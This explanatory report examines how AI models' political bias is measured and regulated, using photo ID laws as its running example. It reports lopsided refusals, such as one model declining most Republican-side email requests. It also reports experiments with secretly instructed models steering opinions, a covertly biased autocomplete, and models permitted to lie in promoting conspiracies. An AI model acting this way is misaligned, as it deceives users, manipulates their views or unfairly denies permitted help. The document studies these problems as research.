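Both companies concentrated on the United States. Anthropic says it did not assess other countries' politics. OpenAI says early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions, which suggests that its method will work there too. Even so, an assistant's scores for the United States may not hold elsewhere. It could cover both sides of voter ID in Nevada but only one side of a dispute about Swedish schools, because its training data contain less about Sweden.

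The Swedish study has the opposite limitation. A model in the middle of Swedish politics may be far from the American middle, so a test based on party positions would need different positions for each country. Mirrored requests are easier to reuse across countries, because "for" and "against" mean the same thing everywhere, but someone local still has to choose the disputes.

Anthropic also concedes that its test covers only one answer to one short prompt at a time. A user who dislikes a balanced answer on photo ID may ask again, reveal how they vote, or tell the assistant to stop hedging. OpenAI's charged prompts capture some of that pressure, but they do not show how the assistant responds later in a long conversation.

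Anthropic's safety tests suggest that this gap between single prompts and long conversations could be large. In the September Anthropic system card, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single risky requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of longer conversations on the subject. The graders used different criteria for the two figures, and politics may not follow the same pattern. Still, a model that passes 98% of paired prompts may not stay even-handed in 98% of long arguments.

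### What a regulator would have to fix

The developers could leave many choices open because their results had no legal consequences. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. A regulator that wanted to penalise a company would have to settle the topics, grader, threshold and sampling in advance.

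The choice of topics matters more than the number of prompts. Anthropic gives each of its 150 topics equal weight. If photo ID were one of them, it would account for nine of the 1,350 pairs, so an assistant could fail all nine and still score 99.3%. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. That would help, but importance changes quickly, and a regulator appointed by one party could choose the subjects on which the other party's favourite assistant does badly. A minimum score for each major topic would at least prevent a good average from hiding a bad result on voting.

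Mirrored requests also need an issue with two sides. A ballot measure such as Nevada's has two sides because people vote yes or no. But someone might support ID checks only if the state provides free cards, or if voters can use documents without a photo. A test with one prompt for photo ID and one against would not show whether the assistant helps that person.

A regulator would have to name the grader model, its version and its instructions, and keep them the same for every company. The model should not come from a company under test. It should grade each pair in both orders, since grader models can favour the first answer. People would have to review a sample of its decisions, especially the borderline ones. If human graders agree on only 85% of pairs, about one verdict in seven would depend on who reviewed it, and a company would surely raise that in court. Experiments with readers would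 also be needed to test whether the grader's verdicts match the slant that ordinary readers see.

A regulator would have to decide both the score at which a pair passes, which Anthropic set at 0.5, and the percentage of pairs that must pass for a company to comply. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 would have met a 95% requirement and Sonnet 4.5, which scored one point lower, would have failed it. To measure a score of about 95% to within one percentage point, a regulator would need roughly 1,800 independent pairs, and more in practice because pairs on the same topic tend to pass or fail together. OpenAI's scale would be harder to use, because a bias score of 0.1 has no meaning outside the test. A regulator could use it to compare companies or to see whether one had improved, but would struggle to explain why 0.10 was lawful and 0.11 was not.

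The regulator also has to choose which version of an assistant to test. OpenAI left web search out of its test because search uses separate systems to find and choose sources. But in April 2026, when Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. If other assistants behave similarly, a test without search would miss most of the answers voters get. The regulator should also test the public version with its system prompt, and repeat the test when the company changes that prompt.

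The date of the sample also matters. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the share in the October sample. Most people wanted information, but on ballot measures and judicial races they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide how to vote. A regulator who based a test on the October sample would include very few such requests, although slanted answers to them could do the most harm.

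Finally, each pair needs several attempts. The Stochastic Parrot asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ten times to write an email to a neighbour for the Republican side and ten times for the Democratic side. The model declined seven of the Republican requests and one of the Democratic ones. This is only one pair, but it shows how a single attempt can mislead. If those were the true rates, a tester who sent each request once would see both emails written 27% of the time and both declined 7% of the time, so about a third of such tests would show no difference between the sides. Running all of Anthropic's pairs ten times would produce 27,000 answers, far more than a panel of people could read carefully, so the regulator would rely on the grader model for nearly all of them.

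## How users judge slant, and whether it moves them

Anthropic and OpenAI both used a language model to decide what counts as bias. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who study politics at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked readers instead. They measured perceived slant, the political lean people say they see in an answer. Under a law based on this measure, the public would decide whether an answer on photo ID was neutral.

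### Asking ten thousand Americans

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, as Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Readers compared pairs of anonymised answers and judged their partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

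On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought the lean was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, had the second largest. The average perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

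One of the answers, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty because an execution leaves no second chance. It did not mention deterrence or victims' families. Readers thought it leaned left.

The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. Readers found the resulting answers less biased and better, and said they would be more likely to use the models that wrote them. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. But the answers also contained more words like "complex" and "balance", so readers may have been reacting partly to tone. A developer could probably improve the rating of the second sample answer in the first section by having it call voter ID a complex issue, even if it still left out the conclusion on turnout.

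*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, a Fox Business article, reports that after OpenAI responded to the findings, the researchers said they were measuring what users perceive, not what companies intend. A panel of readers can therefore judge slant from the answers alone, whereas the intent test in the federal purchasing order also requires evidence of intent.

The three researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that readers saw a leftward lean in every major model except Gemini, and the strongest lean in Grok. Democrats saw a leftward lean in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers had scored as unslanted, ahead of answers slanted towards their own side. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rankings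 are out of date.

### How ratings become a score

Hall and his colleagues average these judgments to get a score. Suppose a regulator does the same with the photo ID answer that would probably satisfy Ofcom, the one that reports both of Cantoni and Pons's findings and each camp's argument. Each reader gives the answer −1 if it seems to favour Democrats, +1 if it seems to favour Republicans and 0 if neither. In this invented example, Democrats give it an average of +0.10, independents 0 and Republicans −0.30. The regulator passes any answer that scores between −0.10 and +0.10.

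| Invented panel | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Democratic city | 45% | 30% | 25% | −0.03 | Passes |
| Evenly divided state | 35% | 30% | 35% | −0.07 | Passes |
| Mostly Republican state | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.13 | Fails |

If two state attorneys general each recruited local residents to judge slant, a company could break the law in one state and obey it in the other with the same answer.

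A nationally representative panel would settle which mix of raters to use, but averaging could still hide disagreement. If Democrats rated an answer +0.50 and an equal number of Republicans rated it −0.50, it would score zero, the same as an answer that nobody found slanted. The regulator could instead require each party's average to be close to zero. The mix would then no longer matter, but either party's raters could veto an answer alone, and the answer in the table would fail because of the Republicans' −0.30.

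The panels would also have to be large. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 0.7, a panel of 200 has a margin of error of about 0.10, which is as wide as the regulator's tolerance. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take nearly 5,000 readers for a single answer, and the assistant would write a different answer for the next user.

### Approval from both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up that year, measured approval instead of slant. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues. They were grouped by their position on each issue rather than by party, which makes sense because many people hold a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. For example, this method would compare supporters of a photo ID requirement with opponents.

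Stray and colleagues wanted answers that both sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally. They first discarded any answer if another had more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the rest, they chose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. A refusal might show no slant, but it would probably do badly on this test because few people on either side would approve of it.

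On an approval scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also got higher approval from the liberal side, but the gaps were smaller. Grok 4.1 was almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but only because neither side liked its answers much. When the researchers told GPT 5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side, approval was 0.69 and 0.68, and this format gave the best compromise on 12 of the 20 issues. People rated answers that argued only for their own side at about 0.75, so presenting both sides reduced approval only slightly.

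Another result is less encouraging for writing reader ratings into law. People rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that gave both sides. They seem to have judged fairness largely by whether the answer agreed with them.

Stray and colleagues also chose issues that depend on values, so their method may work better for asking whether voters should have to prove their identity than for asking whether voter ID laws reduce turnout.

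### Why a balanced answer can look hostile

People who feel strongly about an issue often think that balanced coverage of it is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 with television reports on the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students at Stanford watched the same reports, and each group thought the coverage favoured the other side.

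This is partly because committed readers do not think the other side deserves half the space. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Readers may also notice sentences that challenge their views more than sentences that support them. Someone who believes that voter fraud is common may take the finding that ID laws have no effect on it as a partisan jab, but barely notice the finding on turnout because it seems obvious.

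In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people who trusted AI less thought an automated fact-checker was more biased, and their own opinions on the subject influenced that judgment slightly more.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans that the models leaned left, which is good evidence that the answers did lean left by American standards. If the hostile media effect were the only cause, Democrats would have said the models leaned right. The effect may still help explain why Republicans thought the models leaned further left than Democrats did.

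People can also come to see an assistant as biased because of what others say about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each had a short conversation with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman, shown with Trump for Democrats and with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. The messages made people in both parties more likely to call ChatGPT biased against their side, although the model and its instructions were the same for everyone. Under a law based on perceived slant, a politician could therefore make an assistant non-compliant by attacking it.

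### Whether a slanted assistant changes opinions

Governments have a stronger reason to demand neutrality if slanted answers change what people think. AI models can persuade when told to. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, in which models moved opinions about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Hause Lin and colleagues had models talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Yet Tadepalli found no evidence that AI persuasion is having such effects outside experiments.

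These studies concern assistants that argue a case, while the usual worry about neutrality is about assistants that seem to be informing people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation more directly. It first measured where 43 models stood on various issues. Then 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Some models had secret instructions to argue for one side. Others were among the most liberal or most conservative models on that issue but had no instructions to take a side.

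The secretly instructed models moved people's stated positions by 10.6 percentage points more than the uninstructed ones. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A model that presented both sides had no detectable effect either.

This supports laws aimed at deliberate steering, such as the FTC's theory of deception, more than laws aimed at any lean a model has. But only half of the uninstructed conversations ended on the side the model was expected to favour, about what chance would produce. The leans found in survey questions may hardly have appeared in the chats. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about an uninstructed assistant whose answers on photo ID really are one-sided.

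Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied longer, more natural use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for a single openly persuasive conversation.

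Differences in design can help explain why the two experiments on hidden steering produced different numbers. Aldahoul and colleagues gave people a subject to discuss and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. Kalla waited for the subject to come up, and most people spend little time discussing economic policy with a chatbot. A voter who asks an assistant about photo ID the night before an election is probably closer to the situation in Aldahoul's experiment.

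If a fifth of voters did that with the same secretly steered assistant, a shift of 10.6 points among them would change the overall result by about 2 points, and a shift of 1 point would change it by 0.2 points. Neither change would have reversed California's 60% vote against voter ID, but the larger could decide a close referendum. This calculation is rough because both experiments measured opinions, not votes, and people may change their minds again before they vote.

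An AI assistant can also slant text that people write themselves. Cornell researchers gave people an AI writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side of subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that the two experiments had 2,582 participants. Particle.news's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggestions.

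### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most people in the Cornell experiments thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice that their opinions had changed. The researchers tried warning participants about bias before and after the task, but one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

People can prefer a misleading assistant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. Participants rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative than the ones that debunked them, and came away trusting AI more.

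Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

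The content of the notice still matters. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested that kind of label on 1,500 British adults who talked to a persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a machine. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions to argue for a policy and hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

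That is evidence for rules requiring companies to disclose their instructions, although half the effect remained and people may start to ignore a notice they see every day. It is less clear why warnings failed in the Cornell experiments. Perhaps an argument is harder to resist when you are writing it yourself, or perhaps a general caution about bias did not make people see the suggestions as an attempt to persuade them.

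Warnings also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful and correct common misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The strongest warning about partisan bias reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Of the people who saw that warning, 22.1% completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning. They also wrote more and argued back more. If a law put a bias warning on every political answer, some readers would discount accurate answers too.

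### Perceived slant as a legal standard

A standard based on perceived slant is very appealing because the government would only count readers' judgments, and no official would have to decide what is true about voter ID or how much space the finding on fraud deserves. Readers can also react to loaded wording that a checklist of required arguments would miss, and the standard would apply to new controversies without new rules.

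But readers may be wrong about the facts, and Hall accepts that they may find an inaccurate answer neutral and an accurate one slanted. If most of a panel believed that people often vote under someone else's name, an assistant that said otherwise might fail the panel's test, and its developer could comply by making the answer vaguer. Hall's example of excessive neutrality is a 2024 answer in which Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets.

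Readers also cannot object to an omission they do not know about, such as the finding on fraud that the first sample answer leaves out. Comparing answers side by side, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's readers did, would help if the other answer included the missing finding.

A standard that depends on public opinion would also make it hard for a company to know whether it was obeying the law. An answer could pass in March and fail in October because a campaign had made photo ID more divisive. Hall said that large surveys were too expensive to run regularly and that AI could not yet predict readers' judgments accurately, so a company could not cheaply check its compliance.

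American courts would probably object as well. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a parade permit fee that officials could raise if they expected a hostile crowd, because a rule that depends on listeners' reactions is not content-neutral. Fining a developer because readers disliked its answers would raise the same problem.

The most serious weakness is that an assistant can have less influence when people think it is slanted, and more when they don't. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resist an assistant they believe is biased, while the Cornell participants changed their opinions without noticing any bias. A law that punished perceived slant would penalize most heavily the assistants that readers already distrust. It could easily miss an assistant that was secretly instructed to oppose photo ID and did so in a calm, reasonable tone.

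## Weighting views by evidence, or showing the whole range

A panel of readers can say whether an answer seems slanted, but readers may be wrong about the facts and may not notice a missing position. Evidence weighting deals with the first problem by giving each view space in proportion to its support in evidence or expert opinion. The range-of-views standard deals with the second by requiring an answer to include every reasonable position. If asked about voter photo ID laws, an assistant that weighted views by evidence would concentrate on research about turnout and fraud, while one that showed the whole range would try to list what people want the law to be.

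### Wikipedia's due weight rule

Wikipedia has used a form of evidence weighting for over twenty years. Under a rule called due weight, its volunteer editors must represent each significant view found in reliable sources in proportion to its prominence there. Public opinion does not count, so a belief gets no extra space even if a poll shows that most people hold it.

Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, suggested a rough test in 2003 that editors still use. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. A view that only a tiny minority holds does not belong in a general article, though it may deserve its own. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss people who think the planet is flat, who have a separate article.

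Under this rule, an editor can give a view too much weight by putting it first or describing it in more detail, as well as by giving it too much space. Editors should not state opinions as facts or undisputed facts as opinions. An assistant that followed these rules would report the finding on turnout in its own voice but would say who claims that citizens should have to prove their identity.

Like Ofcom's "due", due weight is a matter of judgment, which Wikipedia's editors settle by arguing in public. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School compared 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica*'s, but the gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. An assistant can copy the due-weight rule much more easily than the editing process, because no one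 with opposing views gets to edit an answer before the user reads it.

### False balance

The main argument for evidence weighting is that equal treatment can make two positions look more evenly matched than the evidence suggests.

In the best-known count, *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, in line with what most climate scientists believed. Each reporter may only have been following the usual practice of calling someone on the other side.

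Newspapers later changed. In 2021 Lucy McAllister and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, published a similar analysis of 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in five English-speaking countries, and judged that about 90% represented climate science accurately. No government had ordered newspapers to weigh the evidence. But the evidence had also become stronger, so the change does not show that journalists would weigh evidence equally well on a newer or messier subject.

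Those studies counted articles without measuring their effect on readers. In an experiment by Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013), 320 people read different articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than people who read only the case against the link.

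Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many members of a panel of economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions on which the economists nearly all agreed and questions on which they were split, even though they had the exact numbers. So an assistant may not be able to undo the effect of a two-sided answer just by adding a statistic. But Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that a plain statement about the weight of the evidence helped to counter false balance on climate change.

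These experiments used factual questions on which experts mostly agreed. Experts have no consensus on whether citizens should have to prove who they are, so giving both sides equal space on that question does not mislead readers about expert agreement and is not false balance.

Taking "in proportion" literally would also produce strange answers. If 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, the other 3% would get nine words in a 300-word answer. Nine words are too few to explain their view, so a sensible writer would give them a full sentence or nothing.

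### Separating preferences from the handling of evidence

Evidence weighting makes it harder to test an assistant for bias. If an assistant criticises one party's claims more often, it may be biased, or that party may have made more false claims. David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, proposed a framework for separating the two explanations in *Theory and Society* in 2026. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, their funding request on Manifund, points out that the federal purchasing order demands both neutrality and truth-seeking but does not explain what to do when they conflict.

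The page defines two quantities. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe some opinions, people or institutions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well the model handles evidence. It combines fair testing of claims, accurate recall, good forecasting and the ability to describe other people's positions properly. Rozado and Tetlock then calculate ideological bias as

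IB = VP × (1 − EI).

A model with a preference of 0.6 has a bias of 0.30 if its integrity is 0.5, but only 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9. If its integrity is perfect, its bias is zero however strong its preference. The reasoning is that a perfectly honest judge who favours one side must have good grounds.

That makes sense for the effect of ID laws on turnout, but much less for whether the laws are worth having. An assistant could report every study on photo ID accurately, argue both camps' cases well and then tell every user to vote for the Nevada amendment. Its epistemic integrity score might be close to 1, so the formula would give it almost no ideological bias, although most people would say it was taking sides. The combined score also mixes different skills, so a model that got better at forecasting could appear less biased even if its answers about photo ID stayed the same.

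The proposed tests are more useful than the formula. One measures preferences by checking how favourably a model describes each side's politicians and policies. The other three measure integrity by checking whether the model applies the same standards to both sides, can state each side's case without caricature, and gives accurate facts and forecasts.

Rozado and Tetlock use a "turnabout test" to check whether a model applies equal standards. A tester could invent two studies of a state's ID law that have the same design and number of voters. In one, turnout falls by two percentage points, and in the other it rises by two. The tester asks the model to rate each study's design. If the model gives the first study eight out of ten and the second six, it is using a double standard, because the studies differ only in their results.

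The wording of a tester's question matters because a careful reader can think two studies are equally well designed and still believe only one. Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result raises the probability of an effect to 94% if it seemed 50% likely beforehand, but only to 64% if it seemed 10% likely. A tester who asked which conclusion to believe could mistake this ordinary reasoning for bias.

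By 2026 Rozado and Tetlock had run turnabout tests on thirty models, and Rozado summarised the results in an update on Manifund. In some tests, the models judged things like mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, and only the politics of the person behind them changed. The models slightly favoured people on the left, and more capable models did so less. In tests that used political material, such as news articles or data on whether a policy had worked, the models favoured the left more strongly, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement.

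Telling the models to be centrist, reason rigorously or ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the difference but did not remove it. The researchers had not yet given the same tasks to people, so nobody could say whether the models did worse than the civil servants or students who might rely on them.

Some of the tests changed the source of a claim, which can be relevant. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that a model told to ignore sources altogether would lose useful information. A study of photo ID by a campaign group deserves more caution than one by researchers with nothing at stake. The fair test is whether the model is equally cautious about campaign groups on both sides.

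### Every reasonable view

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed the other standard, Overton pluralism, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They named it after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public is willing to consider at a given time. They define the window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers. A response satisfies the standard if it includes every answer in that set.

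Which answers qualify depends mostly on the definition of "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The first criterion resembles evidence weighting, but under the second a view can qualify because it is popular.

The same paper describes distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the opinions of a population. A Gallup poll in October 2024 found that 84% of Americans favoured requiring photo ID to vote. A model that matched this split would support photo ID in 84% of its answers and oppose it in the rest, so each user would see only one side. An Overton-pluralistic model has to include both sides, and any positions between them, in every answer.

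Listing the full range of positions would help voters whose views mirrored prompts leave out, such as someone who would accept a photo ID requirement only if the state gave out free cards. It also makes answers longer. A list for photo ID might fit in a paragraph, but one for health care could run to several pages.

### How researchers score the range

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, the first large benchmark for Overton pluralism. They asked 1,209 Americans for their opinions on 60 questions and had them rate, from 1 to 5, how well answers by eight models represented those opinions. The researchers grouped people with similar views and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's average rating reached 4. A model's score is the share of groups it covered, so an answer that covered two groups out of five would score 0.4.

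The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, so a typical answer failed to represent most of the groups. Newer models have since replaced these eight. The threshold is also strict, because a group that gave an answer an average rating of 3.9 counts as completely unrepresented.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes Poole-Dayan's further finding that models with higher coverage tended to be less politically neutral. This may be because a vague answer can seem neutral without expressing anyone's opinion well. But with only eight models, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the correlation.

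Developers can train models to present a range of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained this way outperformed larger models that were only instructed to present several perspectives. Without a length limit, the larger models also wrote much longer answers, so lack of space does not explain their weaker results.

Later benchmarks use opinions that people expressed without a researcher asking. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which breaks online discussions into single opinions and groups similar ones. A model then judges which of these groups of opinions an answer expresses. *DOCKET* (November 2026) uses the comments that Americans send to federal agencies about proposed regulations. It compares AI-written comments with the real ones and scores their claims, framing and style separately.

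*DOCKET* uses a language model to combine similar ways of framing an issue, and this step can change the score a lot. In a typical case it reduces 78 framings to about 25, but in one example it reduces 80 to 13. A text that used five of the combined framings would cover 20% of the list of 25 and 38% of the list of 13. People who write to agencies are also unusual, since many belong to organised campaigns.

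Coverage is the share of people's actual views that an answer includes. An assistant can easily inflate it by listing every position it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend also measuring validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually hold.

Suppose a survey finds five positions on photo ID:

- Everyone should have to show it.
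- Everyone should, provided the state issues free cards.
- Voters should show some proof of identity, but a document without a photo is enough.
- Voters should show nothing at the polls, because officials check their identity when they register.
- Voters should show photo ID and also prove their citizenship.

| Invented answer | Views in the answer | Of these, views in the survey | Coverage | Validity |
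|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents only the first and fourth positions | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Presents the first four positions | 4 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| Lists every position the model can think of | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

The first answer resembles what many people mean by a balanced answer, but it leaves out three of the five positions. If the researchers had treated the second and third positions as one, the same answer's coverage would rise to 50%.

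### Who decides what the evidence shows

A regulator that adopted evidence weighting would need an official account of the research on photo ID, and that account would have changed as new studies appeared. In 2017 Zoltan Hajnal, Nazita Lajevardi and Lindsay Nielson reported that strict ID laws greatly reduced minority turnout. A year later Justin Grimmer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the result was not reliable. An assistant that followed the leading study in 2017 would have given nearly the opposite answer from one that followed the leading study in 2021, a larger one by Cantoni and Pons.

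How much weight a finding deserves depends on the precision of the studies behind it as well as their number. Suppose four small studies find that a law had no effect on turnout, each with a standard error of four percentage points, and one large study finds a drop, with a standard error of one point. If every study counts equally, the drop gets 20% of the weight. Statisticians usually weight studies by their precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard error. The four small studies then have a combined weight of 4 × 1/16 = 0.25, against 1 for the large study, so the drop gets 80%.

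The relevance of evidence also depends on the question. If 5% of registered voters lack the required ID and a law reduces their turnout by three percentage points, total turnout falls by only 0.15 points. A national study could easily miss such a small change. An assistant could correctly report that ID laws have no detectable effect on overall turnout and still mislead someone who wanted to know how the laws affect people without ID.

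Conservatives also object that academics lean left, so a rule that defers to academic research could build that lean into every answer. Defenders of evidence weighting can reply that Grimmer and his colleagues were academics too, and they undermined a finding that suited the Democrats. Researchers correct one another some of the time, and a regulator can assess a study's methods without considering the researchers' politics. This reply is good for a subject with several independent research teams, but weaker where few scholars would want to challenge a popular result. Even the correction on voter ID took a year.

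Loi describes two ways to set standards for an AI's reasoning. One imposes the correct standards from a privileged position. The other, which Loi prefers, gives no one that position and sets rules that keep inquiry open. On photo ID, a regulator taking the second approach might require an assistant to name the studies it relies on and mention serious challenges to them, but the regulator would not certify a conclusion. This would not remove every bias, which Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) think is impossible (*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*), but readers could check the assistant's answer against the studies it names.

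### Who decides which views are reasonable

The range-of-views standard requires someone to list the positions, though not to decide which side has the better evidence. If developers wrote the list, it would include only the positions they had already thought of. A survey is better because it can reveal others.

A survey still needs a cut-off. If a regulator included any position that at least 5% of people hold, a poll of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at that level, and a position with exactly 5% support would make the list about half the time. A cut-off also excludes new ideas, which usually begin with few supporters. No American state strictly required voters to show government-issued photo ID until Indiana did in the mid-2000s, so a list based on the laws of 2000 might have omitted a requirement that most Americans now support.

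What counts as controversial also depends on the place. Showing an identity card at a polling station is uncontroversial in much of Europe, but the requirement divides American politicians. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on AI and differing human preferences and found none that measured Overton pluralism separately by country or social group. A regulator in Germany or Nevada would therefore have to draw up its own list of reasonable views, and a court would want to know how it did so.

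Another option is to ask people on each side whether an answer includes a fair version of their position, even if it also includes others. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests this variant of Stray and colleagues' approval test. The question is much narrower than whether the answer seems slanted, and opponents of photo ID are well placed to judge whether the assistant has described their reasons properly. But someone still has to decide how many sides there are before recruiting people from each.

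Supporters of evidence weighting object that this makes truth depend on who takes part in the debate. The other side can answer that most of the five positions on photo ID differ over values and practical arrangements, so no study could rank them. A person can insist on free ID cards without disagreeing with anyone about turnout. An assistant that gave most of its space to the position with the most academic support would be treating researchers' political preferences as evidence.

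### When a popular view is false

The two standards conflict most directly when many people believe something that the evidence contradicts. Many Americans think that people often vote under someone else's name. Justin Levitt, a law professor, searched for credible allegations of this kind of fraud and found 31 among the more than one billion ballots Americans cast between 2000 and 2014. Some cases surely went unnoticed, but impersonation would be common only if an enormous number had.

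Wikipedia's rule handles this fairly easily. An article on voter fraud can say that impersonation is rare and describe the opposite belief as a belief, because reliable sources discuss how widespread it is. Under Sorensen's definition, the belief seems to qualify as a reasonable answer, since a large part of the population agrees with it. An assistant might try to satisfy both standards like this:

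> Impersonation at polling stations seems to be rare, although it is hard to detect. Many people believe it is common and want photo ID for that reason. Others accept that it is rare but think photo ID would help people trust the result.

This answer includes the popular belief without endorsing it. But in a benchmark like OvertonBench, people who hold a view rate how well the answer represents it, and someone who is sure that fraud is common might give this one a 2 because of its first sentence. If those people were one of five groups and the answer satisfied the other four, it would score 0.8. The developer could perhaps raise the score to 1 by deleting the first sentence. A law that set a minimum score for coverage would give companies a reason to remove accurate corrections. The validity measure would not prevent this, because it checks whether people hold a view, not whether the view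 is true.

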